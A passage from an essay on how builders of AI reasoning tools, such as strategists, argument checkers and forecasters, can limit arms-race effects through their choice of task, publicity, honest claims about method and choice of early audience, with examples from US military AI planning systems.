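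Money spent on an AI strategist would also do more to advance general AI. A ministry that wanted a better strategist would need stronger models, secure data centres and chips to run many plans at once, all of which have other uses. Improving an argument checker would mostly require people to decide what counts as a good argument. A checker that could reliably tell good reasoning from bad does carry a less obvious risk. Forethought notes that AI became so good at programming partly because a computer can test whether code works, and such a checker might let a laboratory train models in the same way on subjects where no such test exists. A checker that only prompts an existing model would add little to this risk, because the laboratory could write the prompts itself.

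The counterfactual favours the strategist, at least in the United States, where the military already has several such tools. In July 2026 the US Army tested COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates and compares plans of action, in an exercise in California. DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* says that the system came out of a partnership of more than four years between two Army organisations, which therefore began before ChatGPT came out. The defence department had announced another system, Agent Network, in June. According to Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, its AI agents scan intelligence and turn it into options for commanders within seconds, while people keep the authority over targets.

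These officials would learn nothing new about what is possible from a non-profit's AI strategist. The defence ministry of a middle-sized country with no such programme could learn a good deal from it, and might conclude that it was years behind. The argument checker would probably have a small effect everywhere, while the strategist would probably have a small effect in Washington and possibly a large one somewhere else.

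### What a builder can control

The choice of task matters most, because it largely determines who will care. A builder can ask how useful the tool would be to someone trying to automate AI research, and how alarmed a government or company would be to learn that a rival had it. Negotiation tools, fact-checkers and argument checkers raise little concern on either question. A general research assistant raises concern on the first, and a military planner on the second. A builder who still wants to make either one can narrow it, for example by giving a research assistant access only to medical papers, but others can easily remove such a limit if the program is public.

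Publicity is harder to decide about, because people can't benefit from a reasoning tool they haven't heard of. Forethought expects adoption and trust to become bottlenecks, and it warns that people could come to rely on an early, mediocre tool that is then hard to displace. If careful builders stay quiet for fear of starting a rush, people may come to trust a less careful builder instead. But builders can choose which successes to publicise. Trading profits are very good for attracting investors but give other users little idea of when to trust the tool. A public record of forecasts, including the bad ones, is more useful to users such as civil servants and less likely to attract hedge funds.

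A builder's claims affect where the money goes. If the builder of a successful forecaster says that it is an ordinary commercial model with a simple program around it, which may be true, the audience learns that general models are better than they thought, and the credit goes to the frontier laboratories. If the builder credits a special method, investors are more likely to fund the builder. The honest account is still better, since people who build a tool for finding the truth should not mislead others about how it works. A builder can at least make that account precise by testing the model alone on the same questions and publishing both scores, so that readers can see how much the added program helped.

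Sellers often leave out such details. An advertisement for Scale AI's e-book *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* promises military planners "real-world results" from the company's work on a defence project called Thunderforge. The page gives no baseline for the 36 per cent. A claim like this can spread through a ministry as easily as a careful result, and an official who later asks for money will probably quote the number without asking what the baseline was.

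A builder can also choose who sees the tool first. Staff at a frontier laboratory would mostly learn from a demonstration which uses people value, and their company, which has far more resources, may then build the tool itself. Auditors, parliamentary researchers and journalists could make good use of an argument checker but have no budget for chips. Defence ministries and investors have the largest budgets and are the most likely to respond by buying computing power. Finnveden expected working with governments to involve more friction, and suggested improving the tools elsewhere before offering them to governments. Builders who follow this advice for practical reasons will also delay the demonstration to the audience most likely to overreact, though probably only until a competitor with a product to sell reaches that audience.
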